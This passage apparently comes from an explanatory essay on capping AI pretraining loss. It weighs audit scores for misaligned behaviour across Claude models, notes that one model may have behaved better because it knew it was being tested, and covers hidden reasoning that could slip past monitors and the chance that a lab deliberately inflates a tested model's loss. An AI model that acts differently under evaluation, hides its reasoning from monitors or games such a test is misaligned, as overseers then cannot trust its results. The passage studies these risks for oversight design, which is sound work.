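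He supports this with four Claude models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit, their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. And the comparison varies only the base model, while the objection is about heavier later training on a weaker base.

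Pachocki's worry about hidden reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more without written reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he replies that the models used as monitors also improve. Neither side has measured the two risks on a common scale, so the data are not enough to determine whether a given gain in ability is safer when it comes from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

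Larsen and colleagues add that a limit on loss would not stop research into better training methods. Companies would accumulate improvements they weren't allowed to use, which could cause a sudden jump if someone stole them or the limit were lifted. Nearly every way of slowing AI development has some version of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit on loss, preferably combined with other measures. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power or delays before companies use new models.

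Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model: a capability index, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much it speeds up AI research. This seems the better use of loss. A fall in loss warns a developer before later training starts, but a company can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss.

### What a shared test would need

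The companies would first have to score their models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together such a dataset fairly easily. It should mix code, web pages and other writing, because Ivanov found that losses on single datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on mixtures. It should also be large enough that the differences between successive models, which may be only 0.03 nats, do not depend on a few files.

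Scoring in bits per byte would remove the dispute over token counts, but the rules would also have to cover models that don't predict one token at a time. Text-diffusion models, for example, refine a whole passage together and usually give only a lower bound on its probability, which makes their loss look higher than it is.

Someone other than the developers would have to keep the text and run the test. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name an adjudicator, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator could run the test without the company handing over its weights or seeing the text in advance. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the tested base model is the one behind the company's strongest system, and look for signs that someone had deliberately raised its loss.

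The test text should also come from a fixed date after every company's training cutoff, which would prevent most leaks into the training data, and the companies should submit models with similar cutoffs. But a limit set on the 2026 text would not be equally strict on the 2027 text, because the lowest achievable loss differs between them. An evaluator who replaced the text every year would have to convert the limit by scoring the same older models on both texts, so companies would have to keep their old base models available for testing.
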